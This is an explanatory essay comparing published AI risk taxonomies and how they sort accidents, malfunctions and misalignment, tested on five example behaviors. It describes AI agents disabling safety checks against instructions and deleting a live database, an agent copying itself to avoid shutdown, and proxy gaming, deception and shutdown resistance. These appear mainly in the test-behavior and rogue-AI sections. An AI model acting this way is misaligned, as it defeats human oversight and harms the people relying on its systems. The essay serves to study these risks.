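# How Published AI Risk Taxonomies Since 2023 Classify Mistakes and Malfunctions

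## What the taxonomies sort, and by what criteria

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence into named groups. Researchers, governments and the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have published many taxonomies since 2023. Most have an obvious category for criminals who use an AI system to attack someone, and many have one for AI systems that people can no longer control. Serious harm is harder to place when no person wanted it and the AI system that caused it was not trying to gain or keep power, resources or freedom from oversight.

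The published answers differ. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed overviews of catastrophic AI risks. One sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Another uses malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and a third uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Chin judged the choice of categories "fairly subjective". The event just described could go under malfunctions, mistakes, organizational risks or, by some definitions, misalignment.

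### What a taxonomy is for

This variety need not be a problem. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, point out that one could sort AI harms by whether they occurred on a prime-numbered day of the month. That taxonomy would be exhaustive, since every harm would fall into one of two groups, but it would be useless. They consider a taxonomy worthwhile only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful measures.

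*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups together pathways to harm that call for similar countermeasures. It states that its groups overlap and leave gaps. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell aim for a stricter scheme, a decision tree that gives every society-wide harm from AI exactly one place. A behavior that fits two headings or none would therefore reveal a defect in *TASRA*, while the DeepMind scheme allows for such cases.

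The headings matter because each has its own remedies. For intentional harm, Chin lists checks on customers' identities and stronger security around the model. For unintentional harm, Chin lists better accountability and analysis of why AI incidents happened. A company that files an event under the wrong heading may vet its customers when it should be testing its software.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

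Before 2023, people commonly divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this the prevailing approach and argued that it missed a great deal. They used "misuse" to mean people using AI unethically, most clearly when the intent is malicious, and "accident risk" to mean harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

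They objected that both ideas draw attention to the last step in a causal chain. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better vision software would not have removed these pressures or turned the brake back on.

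Technology can also do damage when it works as intended and nobody abuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, and on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring about the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore asked analysts to add a structural perspective, which examines how AI changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act, and how those incentives shape AI. As a rough test, they suggested that the accident or misuse view is enough if a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have greatly reduced the risk. If the risk would have stayed about the same whatever any one agent did, the cause is structural.

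Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a way of looking at events, including accidents, so in 2019 there was little need to decide whether the Uber crash was an accident or a structural problem. It was both. Later taxonomies treat structural or systemic risk as a separate category and draw its boundary in different places, which raises the question of where the crash belongs.

The older division also handles negligence poorly. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* interpreted it as claiming that much of the existential risk from AI (the risk to humanity's survival or long-term future), perhaps most of it, comes from negligent but unintended events, which would fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that when a product is already on the market, calling something an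 "accident" excuses nobody. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, he noted, and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the term "structural" suggested that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. He agreed that "accident" does convey a lack of blame outside the deployment of products. Because the word can be taken either way, "accident" from here on means a harmful event that no person intended, whoever may be at fault.

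### Other ways to sort

The harms at issue here are all unintended, so telling them apart requires a criterion other than human intent.

One possible criterion is what the system knew. Shah and colleagues rely on it heavily, in a special sense of "know" that needs its own discussion. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows the idea in its simplest form, with a grading prompt that instructs an AI model to judge transcripts in which an AI assistant enters an override code, the code stops an emergency alert, and a person dies. If the assistant understood what the code would do and used it anyway, the judge must mark the act as harmful. If the assistant thought the code would send help, the judge must mark it as not harmful, since such a misunderstanding is "tragic but not murderous". Sorting by knowledge separates cases that look identical from outside, but it is difficult because the judge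 must infer what the assistant understood from the transcript alone.

Critch and Russell use a different criterion, accountability. They classify risks by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The actors are the people and institutions that create the technology, so the machine's knowledge is not a criterion.

A taxonomy can also ignore causes and sort by the kind of harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes one such scheme from DeepMind, published by Weidinger and colleagues in 2022, whose six main groups include misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. It also describes a cause-based scheme by Yampolskiy with three axes: whether the source was a human or an AI, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. False medical advice would count as misinformation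 in the DeepMind scheme whatever its cause, but it could fit several categories in Yampolskiy's, depending on how it came about. Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy's axes assume creators with a single intention. There may be no such intention when several AI systems, built by different people for different purposes, interact.

Chin adds a distinction, called competency, between harm a model does by failing at something people want and harm it does by succeeding at something they do not want. Both can be unintended, but a more capable model would tend to fail less, while its unwanted successes might do more harm.

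Some taxonomies also consider how severe a harm is and whether it can be undone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that world leaders initiated at a 2023 summit, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Severity is therefore part of every risk, but it need not determine how risks are divided into categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats causes and severity as separate topics. Other schemes that Chin reviewed also record reversibility. Everyday software work clearly needs some such measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two coding agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or changing files. One makes a minor syntax error and the other deletes a whole branch of a code repository. An evaluation that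 records only whether the task succeeded gives both the same score.

### Misalignment, power-seeking and loss of control

Reliability is the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends. A system can be unreliable because it lacks skill or information, or because something is wrong with its goals. Problems with goals are usually called "misalignment", but writers define the term differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that some philosophers apply the word to an agent's goals, others to its behavior, and others to several things at once.

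Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behavior narrowly, as unintended behavior that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. A system built to make money on the stock market might misjudge whether a share will rise, and lose money. Its designer did not intend the loss, but the system was not misaligned, because it had the right objective and pursued it badly. Carlsmith compares such a failure to an employee who gives a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee who steals from the company. The contrast is intuitive, but Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous account of it and doubts that the line will always be deep or easy to draw. Several of the disagreements between taxonomies start from this distinction.

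Misaligned behavior need not involve power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from human control beyond what the assigned task needs. Carlsmith describes an AI system that is supposed to send electricity to two towns but, because its objectives are flawed, supplies only one in certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to hack into more computers or stop engineers from taking it off the grid.

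How much room this leaves for misalignment without power-seeking depends on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. It holds that power helps with almost any objective, so an advanced agent that plans strategically in pursuit of a bad objective should, by default, tend to seek power. If that is right, misaligned systems that don't seek power may become rarer as agents grow more capable, and a taxonomy could perhaps do without a separate heading for them. But the hypothesis concerns advanced planners with bad objectives, so it gives no reason to expect fewer accidents from a system that has good objectives but wrong information.

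The meaning of "loss of control" varies more than that of any other term in this area. Bengio and colleagues use it strictly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date", and observes that a chatbot that gets around a guardrail is technically a loss of control event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even long discussions of the subject seldom define control, and proposes defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption to something they depend on, such as the food supply, would be enough. The definition is coherent, but it brings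 many ordinary failures under a term that most readers associate with takeover. Below, the term has its strict sense unless a source specifies another.

Control and alignment are also distinct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that a system perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also control an unaligned one. Researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for highly capable systems. Neither property guarantees safety, because an aligned and fully controlled system can still do damage if it lacks a relevant fact.

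### Five test behaviors

Definitions this slippery are easier to compare on fixed facts. Five behaviors, lettered A to E, supply them.

- A: A chatbot helps to draft a legal brief and cites a court precedent that does not exist.
- B: An agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, which burns out and causes a power cut. The line needed maintenance, and nothing had told the agent so.
- C: A research system designs a new compound at a user's request. The compound has a destructive property that the system could not have predicted.
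- D: An agent has instructions to leave a safety check on. The check stands in the way of its task, so it switches the check off, finishes the job and makes no other use of its freedom. On a small scale the result is a lost file. On a large scale a national payment system fails.
- E: An agent faces shutdown and copies itself to another server in order to keep running.

Behavior A has already happened. Bengio and colleagues list invented precedents in legal briefs among the documented failures of general-purpose AI. B and C come from Shah and colleagues. Their model for the compound is ice-nine, a fictional substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. They also mention mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which an AI system might have developed without understanding the danger if scientists had not already warned about it. B and C differ in that somebody could have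 told the grid agent about the line, but nobody could have told the research system about the compound.

E is a contrasting case of power-seeking. Carlsmith's examples include making backup copies and resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been led to treat as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) to new servers.

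D is the hardest of the five, and there is good evidence that agents behave this way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which frontier models knowingly violated a constraint in pursuit of a performance target. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) found that, even without an attacker, helpful agents that run into errors in their environment drift into unguided exploration that includes unsafe actions. Such behavior turned up in 164 of 208 combinations of model, surrounding software and type of behavior. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a study of web agents in which the agents broke the policy they had to follow in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. Outside these tests, a coding agent deleted a live database in the Replit incident.

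D is hard to classify because the agent removes a piece of human oversight, and Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include resisting attempts to monitor a system. But the agent switches off the check only to finish the job, so D belongs among the harms that involve no attempt to gain power. Someone could reply that the instruction to leave the check on was part of the job, so switching it off went beyond what the task needed. The two scales raise a separate difficulty. The agent does the same thing for the same reason in both, and only the damage differs, so a scheme that sorts purely by cause must put the lost file and the failed payment system under one heading.

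## Critch and Russell: sorting by who is accountable

*TASRA* ("a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI") appeared in June 2023. Critch and Russell wrote it partly because other AI researchers had asked for more concrete descriptions of the dangers. Most research on these risks had focused on a single advanced system with the wrong goals. Critch and Russell thought this too narrow, because many interacting systems can also harm a society, as can people who misuse a system that does just what its user wants. Their taxonomy starts from the people who made the technology.

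### Five questions, six types

The taxonomy covers harm that AI technology has caused on the scale of a whole society, including harm to individuals if enough of them suffer it. Five yes-or-no questions then classify the harm, and the first "no" determines its type.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".
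2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, "willful indifference".
5. Were they mainly state actors? If not, it is Type 5, "criminal weaponization". If they were, it is Type 6, "state weaponization".

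The real-life example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010. Interactions among stock-trading algorithms from various companies took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage. No single firm had caused the crash, and Shah and colleagues would probably call it a structural risk.

Type 1 also contains the most elaborate of the paper's fictional stories, the "production web". Competing software firms sell tools that automate management, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Eventually a group of fully automated companies trade mostly with one another, pursuing objectives that their software learned by imitating business leaders. Those objectives conflict with human survival, and the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell classify the story as diffusion of responsibility because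 no one group built the web, though many readers would call it a story about misaligned AI.

### Why a tree

*TASRA* models its tree on fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. The engineer puts the event to avoid at the root. Each branching point tests a condition, such as whether a subsystem is working or how warm the room is. If the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, the end points together cover all possible circumstances. *TASRA* is exhaustive only in the sense that every society-wide harm must fall somewhere in the tree, because a yes-or-no question always has an answer. Questions 2 to 5 make sense only if the creators had some shared expectation or intention, and Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge for cases where the creators had none.

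Critch hoped the paper would persuade a wider public that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks. An exhaustive taxonomy can still be unhelpful, as the example of prime-numbered days showed, so the case for this one depends on the questions it asks. Critch and Russell chose accountability because they think it is closely relevant to where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

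Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticize fault trees as a tool for AI. They observe that an engineer can assess a power network by drawing its generators, transformers and breakers and combining their failure rates. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts this way, and it may fail in ways that no diagram shows. I do not think this undermines *TASRA*'s claim to be exhaustive, since its questions concern what the creators expected, not which component broke. Even when a failure is of a new kind, the system's creators either foresaw a substantial risk or did not. However, the tree does not help an engineer find the fault.

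Two people can also follow the same tree and arrive at different types. Under Type 5, Critch and Russell imagine that someone alters an algorithm for piloting delivery drones so that the drones carry explosives. The people who wrote the algorithm wanted to deliver parcels. If they are the "creators", the answer to question 4 is no, and the event cannot be Type 5. It might be Type 2, for which the paper's examples include the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. The event is Type 5 only if the person who altered the software counts as its creator. The tree can classify every harm, but only after somebody decides whose expectations matter.

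### Accidents and misalignment under the same headings

Most of the harms that nobody intended fall under Type 2 or Type 3, and one story from each shows what separates them.

In the Type 2 story, a social media company wants better software for detecting hate speech. Its researchers train a text generator to produce a large volume of artificial hate speech for testing. The output is inventive, and the detection software improves. Then the collection accidentally leaks onto the internet, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults".

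In the Type 3 story, "The Corrupt Mediator", a company sells software for settling conflicts between large institutions. Neighboring governments adopt it to negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns strategies that increase user engagement, which its makers treat as a sign of good performance. It gets good at resolving short-term disputes to the satisfaction of the officials involved, while the agreements between their governments grow ever more complex. The governments come to depend on the software to conduct foreign affairs, trade declines, and wars become more frequent.

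The text generator did what its developers wanted, and the accident came from how people handled its output. The mediator was misaligned in the general sense, since what it learned to do conflicted with what everyone wanted from it. But Type 2 and Type 3 differ in how much impact the developers expected, not in whether the harm came from an accident or misalignment. If the mediator had started as a free research prototype that its developers expected to have little impact, the same software could have done the same damage to the same governments, and the harm would be Type 2.

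In the Type 4 story, a company's automated testing system learns to win users by making them create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Critch and Russell compare this directly to the mediator in the Type 3 story. This time, some employees notice and complain. An outside auditor cannot make sense of the system and finds no fault, and the company, which is earning a lot of money, carries on. The software behaves much as the mediator did, but the type changes because people in the company had warning.

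So the AI system's goals and knowledge never decide the type. Critch and Russell discuss such goals at some length within Type 3. They explain that if training rewards a system purely for favorable user feedback, it might earn some of that feedback by deceiving the user about how helpful it is. If the reward depends on engagement, the system might create new problems that make the user rely on it more, which they call racketeering. It also has an incentive to stop the user from turning it off. Type 3 therefore includes both this last incentive, which is the core of most accounts of power-seeking AI, and products that merely disappoint.

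Critch and Russell suggest a remedy called the assistance game, a mathematical model of a person and an AI system as two players. The system's objective is to serve the person's preferences, which it is uncertain about and must learn from the person's behavior. Deceiving the person would be a poor strategy because it would corrupt the information the system learns from. Critch and Russell concede that malfunctions can still occur if designers specify the game incorrectly, and that the simple version does not deal with technology that changes people's preferences.

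### Accountability as a criterion

Sorting by accountability is practical because investigators can often use a company's test plans, risk assessments and internal complaints to learn what it expected. Establishing what an AI model understood is much harder. The method also identifies someone who can make changes, unlike a finding that "the system made an error."

The distinction between Type 2 and Type 3 is also useful, though it looks odd. Another Type 2 story concerns a chatbot that advises people on stress. It does well in a six-month trial that did not recruit whole groups of friends. Once more than half of people in their twenties use the bot, friends who have all been advised to "get some distance" from their stressors leave their jobs and colleges together. The advice was harmless at the scale of the trial. Critch and Russell propose that AI systems should become more cautious as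 the number of running copies grows. This remedy follows from asking about expected impact, and a taxonomy organized around the system's goals might not have led to it.

But the first question is getting harder to answer. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability weakens when several roles, teams or levels of management share it, until no single actor is answerable for a bad outcome. Critch and Russell treat a company as one unit, which avoids this difficulty without solving it. *No One to Blame* also describes a newer mechanism, recursive diffusion, in which AI models train other models, agents start sub-agents, and user feedback alters the system, so the chain of accountability keeps changing. If this becomes the normal way to build AI products, more and more harm will qualify as Type 1. The taxonomy is meant to find the responsible party, but it would then put a large share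 of cases under a heading that means no one in particular is responsible.

Question 3 has an odd consequence for frontier AI companies. A few weeks before *TASRA* appeared, leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An executive who signed it can hardly claim to have expected no substantial risk. Taken literally, the tree classifies any unintended disaster from that executive's company as Type 4, "willful indifference", even if the company spent heavily on preventing it. A company that had never considered safety would get the milder label "worse than expected". Critch and Russell may have meant the question to apply to a particular product rather than to AI in general, but the tree would still have no type for creators who foresaw a danger, worked hard to prevent it and failed.

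For harms that nobody intended, the most serious drawback of sorting by accountability is that it puts ignorant systems and scheming ones in the same category. One version of the mediator might have no model of international trade and be unable to tell that it is doing damage. Another might understand the damage and hide it so that its customers will not switch it off. Both are Type 3, because their makers expected good results. Yet better information might fix the ignorant version, while the scheming one already has that information and would need retraining or containment. Shah and colleagues separate such cases by what the system knew. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does the same, reserving "misalignment" for systems that knowingly act against their developer's intent and "accidents" for harm that follows when people or AI systems do not realize the consequences of a decision.

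Later uses of *TASRA* support this. *Risk Amplifiers*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, borrows the paper's description of Type 3, well-intentioned projects that go wrong, and puts it under the heading "Accidents". In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) sorted risks from dozens of published frameworks into 24 subdomains. They placed *TASRA*'s risks in four of these: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They did not use the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, even though *TASRA* discusses deception and resistance to shutdown. Their policy was to code risks as they appeared in the original papers, and Critch and Russell present these behaviors as details of a type with another name. Chin avoids the problem by recording separately whether harm was intentional,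 whether it came from humans, AI or both, and whether one agent or several were involved.

### Placing the five behaviors

*TASRA* covers only harm on the scale of a society, which excludes most everyday AI failures. It also excludes the fatal Uber crash, although the account of the engineers and the disabled brake is the kind of evidence needed to answer its questions. The five test behaviors therefore can't be classified until the scale of their harm is specified.

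- **A, the invented precedent.** One false citation in one brief is too small. If invented precedents spread through so many courts that rulings became unreliable, the harm would be Type 3, provided the developer had expected its chatbot to change society and had not foreseen a substantial risk. If the developer had foreseen one, it would be Type 4. The lawyer who failed to check the citation does not affect the type.
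- **B, the overloaded line.** A local power cut is probably too small, and a national blackout is large enough. Anyone who builds an agent to run a power grid expects a major impact, so a blackout that the builders did not foresee is Type 3. The agent's ignorance of the maintenance record is irrelevant to that result. If several firms built the agent and none was primarily accountable, the blackout is Type 1.
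- **C, the destructive compound.** If the compound caused widespread harm, the type would depend on the ambitions of the people who built the research system. It is Type 2 if they thought of it as a modest laboratory tool and Type 3 if they expected it to transform chemistry. A builder who had expected such systems to produce dangerous substances would move the case to Type 4, even though nobody could have predicted this particular compound.
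- **D, the disabled safety check.** The lost file is outside the taxonomy. The failed payment system is inside it, usually as Type 3, and as Type 4 if the company knew that its agents override checks and expected this to endanger society. The agent broke an explicit instruction, but that has no bearing on the type.
- **E, the copy on another server.** Copying itself harms nobody, so this behavior has no type until something worse follows. If the surviving agent went on to cause a national emergency, the harm would be Type 3 or Type 4 by the same test as the failed payment system, although this agent was trying to avoid shutdown and the other was only trying to finish its job.

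## Center for AI Safety: organizational risks and rogue AIs

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) divide catastrophic risks among four sources and assign each a different kind of cause. Unlike *TASRA*, which appeared the same month, the overview has a separate type for an AI system that pursues goals of its own. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization that Hendrycks directs, and they wrote the overview for a general audience.

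- **Malicious use** has an intentional cause. Someone uses AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen.
- **AI race** has an environmental or structural cause. Competition pushes companies and militaries to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand decisions over to them, although this is in no one's interest.
- **Organizational risks** have an accidental cause. Accidents arise because AI systems and the organizations that build them are complex.
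- **Rogue AIs** have an internal cause. The system itself pursues goals that conflict with people's interests.

Harm that nobody intended and no race provoked must therefore be either accidental or internal, and the two are hard to keep apart.

### Organizational risks

Organizational risks have their own category because disasters happen even without malice or competition. The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, when the space race had largely died down. At the state-run Chernobyl nuclear plant, a poorly prepared night crew mishandled a safety test. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and at least 66 people died.

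These examples show that accidents can happen without competition. They are less convincing evidence that organizational failings are separate from pressure to perform. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves blame the Challenger disaster partly on a culture of keeping up the pace of launches. *AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety's web summary of the overview, warns against putting profit before safety under both "AI race" and organizational risks. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes under the first, and under the second it names putting profit before safety as a particular reason to expect accidents. The fatal Uber crash would also fit both categories, because it involved a disabled brake and worries about competitors.

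The overview's main example from AI development is a mistake at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting replies. While tidying their code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. Training ran overnight without anyone stopping it, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Other researchers made a similar change on purpose in 2022, when they changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss that experiment under malicious use, so much the same technical change can fall under different headings depending only on intent.

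The theory behind the category comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag covered lights showing valve positions, and the operators failed to notice that a critical valve was closed. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, explains that the theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. Extra safety equipment can make matters worse, since two monitoring systems may give an operator contradictory instructions.

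Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to be harder to manage than nuclear power, because AI developers lack the well-established theory that reactor engineers rely on. Faults can also stay hidden for a long time. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people, turned out to have a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. The overview therefore advises organizations to concentrate on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes, as well as on preventing accidents.

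Its first remedy is safety culture. Staff should treat safety as one of their goals, not as a constraint on their work, and should be able to raise concerns without fear of punishment. The model is the "high reliability organization", such as an air traffic control service or an aircraft carrier, which runs hazardous technology with few serious accidents. But Hendrycks says in the textbook that the dispute between this optimistic theory and Perrow's is unsettled. Such organizations have had several near misses, which could be evidence of good safeguards or of good luck. They also tend to understand their technology almost completely and to have changed it little for decades. Neither is true of companies building frontier AI, so the record of these organizations is only weak evidence that a good culture would protect an AI company.

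The overview also recommends that a company appoint a chief risk officer, set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, and hire outsiders to look for hazards. The company should also have to present evidence that a training plan is safe before training begins. A fictional story in the overview shows how such arrangements can fail. A chief risk officer twice warns that a company's protections against hacking are too weak, the other executives object, and the officer eventually resigns. Terrorists later use the company's newest model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. Although terrorists do the damage, Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story under organizational risks because the weakness they want to correct is in the company.

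A further remedy is layered defense, which safety engineers often picture as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes line up. The textbook suggests that one more layer might often remove about 90% of the remaining risk. Three such layers would let through one case in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). That calculation assumes the layers fail independently, but an agent that can switch off one check may be able to switch off the next.

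Later in the same chapter, Hendrycks reports that safety engineers largely consider this kind of model too simple for complex systems. For example, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every component worked as designed. Sensors registered the unfolding of the craft's legs as a landing, so the software shut off the thrusters too early. Testing each part separately would not have revealed the problem.

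### Rogue AIs

The overview describes four ways in which a system might escape its developers' control.

Because what people want is hard to measure, developers give an AI system a measurable stand-in, or proxy. Proxy gaming occurs when the system finds a way to score well on the proxy without achieving the real goal. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a place where it could hit three targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more points than it could have by racing normally.

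Another example is software that identified patients who needed extra care, partly by how much their treatment had recently cost. Less money went to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so the software identified fewer than half of the Black patients it should have. "Rogue" is an odd word for this, because the designers had chosen a bad measure and the software did not search for a loophole.

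Goal drift means that a system's goals change over time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to how people who want money for what it buys can come to want it for its own sake. A system that learns from rewards might likewise start to value conditions that often accompanied a reward. In a large population of agents, imitation and competition could also shift the whole group's goals. This could happen only if systems keep adapting or developers keep updating them. The overview's examples of drift all come from people and societies, and Hendrycks and colleagues call this part of their argument the most speculative.

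*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates power-seeking with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so even this simple goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. The last mechanism, deception, covers systems that only appear to be under control. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. A more capable system might behave well throughout testing and then pursue other goals once it could resist correction.

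Hendrycks and colleagues state that proxy gaming and goal drift can cause harm even when an AI does not intentionally seek power. The robot arm example suggests that deception can too, since the arm's behavior earned its reward and involved no attempt to gain power. Only power-seeking itself requires such an attempt. Most of the mechanisms under the label "rogue AIs" can produce ordinary, limited failures as well as the takeover that the label suggests.

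### Behavior D under both headings

The flipped reward sign and the boat race both happened at OpenAI. In each, the researchers rewarded something they did not want, and neither system sought power. Yet the overview puts the flipped sign under organizational risks and the boat race under rogue AIs. One reasonable defense is that a colleague reviewing the code could have spotted the wrong sign, while points looked like a sensible measure of success in a racing game. But in both cases, someone watching the training and ready to stop it could have limited the damage. Critics could also classify the cases the other way, blaming the company's testing for the boat race and the training method for the language model's pursuit of a flawed objective.

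Many harmful acts that involve no bid for power can also be classified as either organizational accidents or rogue-AI problems, depending on whether one considers the developer or the AI's objective.

Behavior D, in which an agent switches off a safety check to finish its job and a payment system fails, shows why the choice matters. The company gave the agent the means to disable the check and relied on an instruction not to do so. Several of the overview's design principles would help. Separation of duties would put the check under the control of a person or system other than the agent, and redundancy would add a second check. Loose coupling would keep a local fault from spreading through the national system. An audit might also have uncovered earlier cases in which the agent lost a file in the same way, which the company could have treated as warnings.

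Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing jobs, as a proxy for finishing them within the rules. Switching off the check would then improve its score, much as circling the targets did in the boat race. Moving the check out of reach would not change this objective, so the agent might find another shortcut. The overview's remedies for rogue AIs are mostly technical, such as making the AI systems that oversee training harder to fool and finding better ways to see what a model has learned.

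The proxy-gaming explanation needs evidence about the agent, whose objective may have been sound if it disabled the check because it wrongly believed the check was broken. The organizational explanation holds either way, so the company can act on it at once. Acting on that explanation alone would be risky, though. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a system may come to want power for its own sake if gaining power often coincides with success. By the same process, an agent that regularly finishes jobs by disabling checks might come to value freedom from checks. This is speculative, but it is a reason to examine how the agent was trained even after the company has corrected the agent's permissions.

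### Links between the sources, and later versions

This is consistent with the overview, which expects its four sources of risk to interact. In one example, an AI race leads a company to save money on information security, its model leaks, and a malicious person gets hold of it. In another, competition and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake gains in capability for gains in safety. Their company then releases a powerful system that it cannot control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that broad measures against ongoing harms can also reduce the risk of the worst outcomes. Their scheme has no rule for deciding which source to record when one event has several.

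The Center's website still uses the four categories, and so does the textbook, with some changes in emphasis. Hendrycks links organizational risks to a chapter on safety engineering and rogue AIs to a chapter on making single AI systems safe, but calls the match imperfect. Proxy gaming appears in both chapters. Hendrycks treats it as a robustness problem in the single-system chapter and discusses deception and power there under alignment. In the engineering chapter, he analyzes proxy gaming like any other industrial hazard, with measures to prevent it, such as giving the system fewer resources, and measures to limit the damage, such as improving the tools that detect unusual behavior.

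*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) made a larger change by organizing AI risk as a matter of national security, with three threats: rival states, rogue actors and loss of control. Organizational risk is no longer a heading. Three of the four original causes remain as routes to loss of control, which can come about structurally, intentionally or by accident. The accident described is a runaway cycle in which AI systems conduct AI research without people. The paper cites the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl to argue for safeguards against accidents that would let uncontrolled AI spread. A payment system that fails for a day and then recovers does not clearly fit any of the three threats.

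### Where the five behaviors belong

The 2023 overview covers catastrophes, but it uses small incidents to show how larger ones might begin, so its four sources of risk can apply to all five behaviors.

The invented court precedent (A) is far too small to be a catastrophe, and the textbook leaves "harmful malfunctions" to other writers. Its cause is closest to an organizational risk, since a company released an unreliable product. It would be closer to the rogue AI category if training had rewarded the chatbot for answers that merely sounded right. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers sometimes accidentally reward false statements when human evaluators believe them.

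The overloaded power line (B) is an organizational accident and closely resembles Three Mile Island, where the operators also didn't know something about the state of their equipment. Nothing was wrong with the agent's objective, but one of the most relevant remedies appears under rogue AIs, where the overview advises against using AI in critical infrastructure if shutting it down would be extremely costly.

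The destructive compound (C) is also an organizational risk. The overview's discussion of accidents includes thalidomide and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whose dangers people discovered only after using them widely. The overview recommends expert testing and slow release, which might limit the harm from a new compound even if nobody could have predicted that harm. If the user had wanted a weapon, the case would be malicious use.

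The disabled safety check (D) belongs under organizational risks. It also belongs under rogue AIs if a flawed objective explains the agent's choice. The classification is the same for the lost file and the failed payment system.

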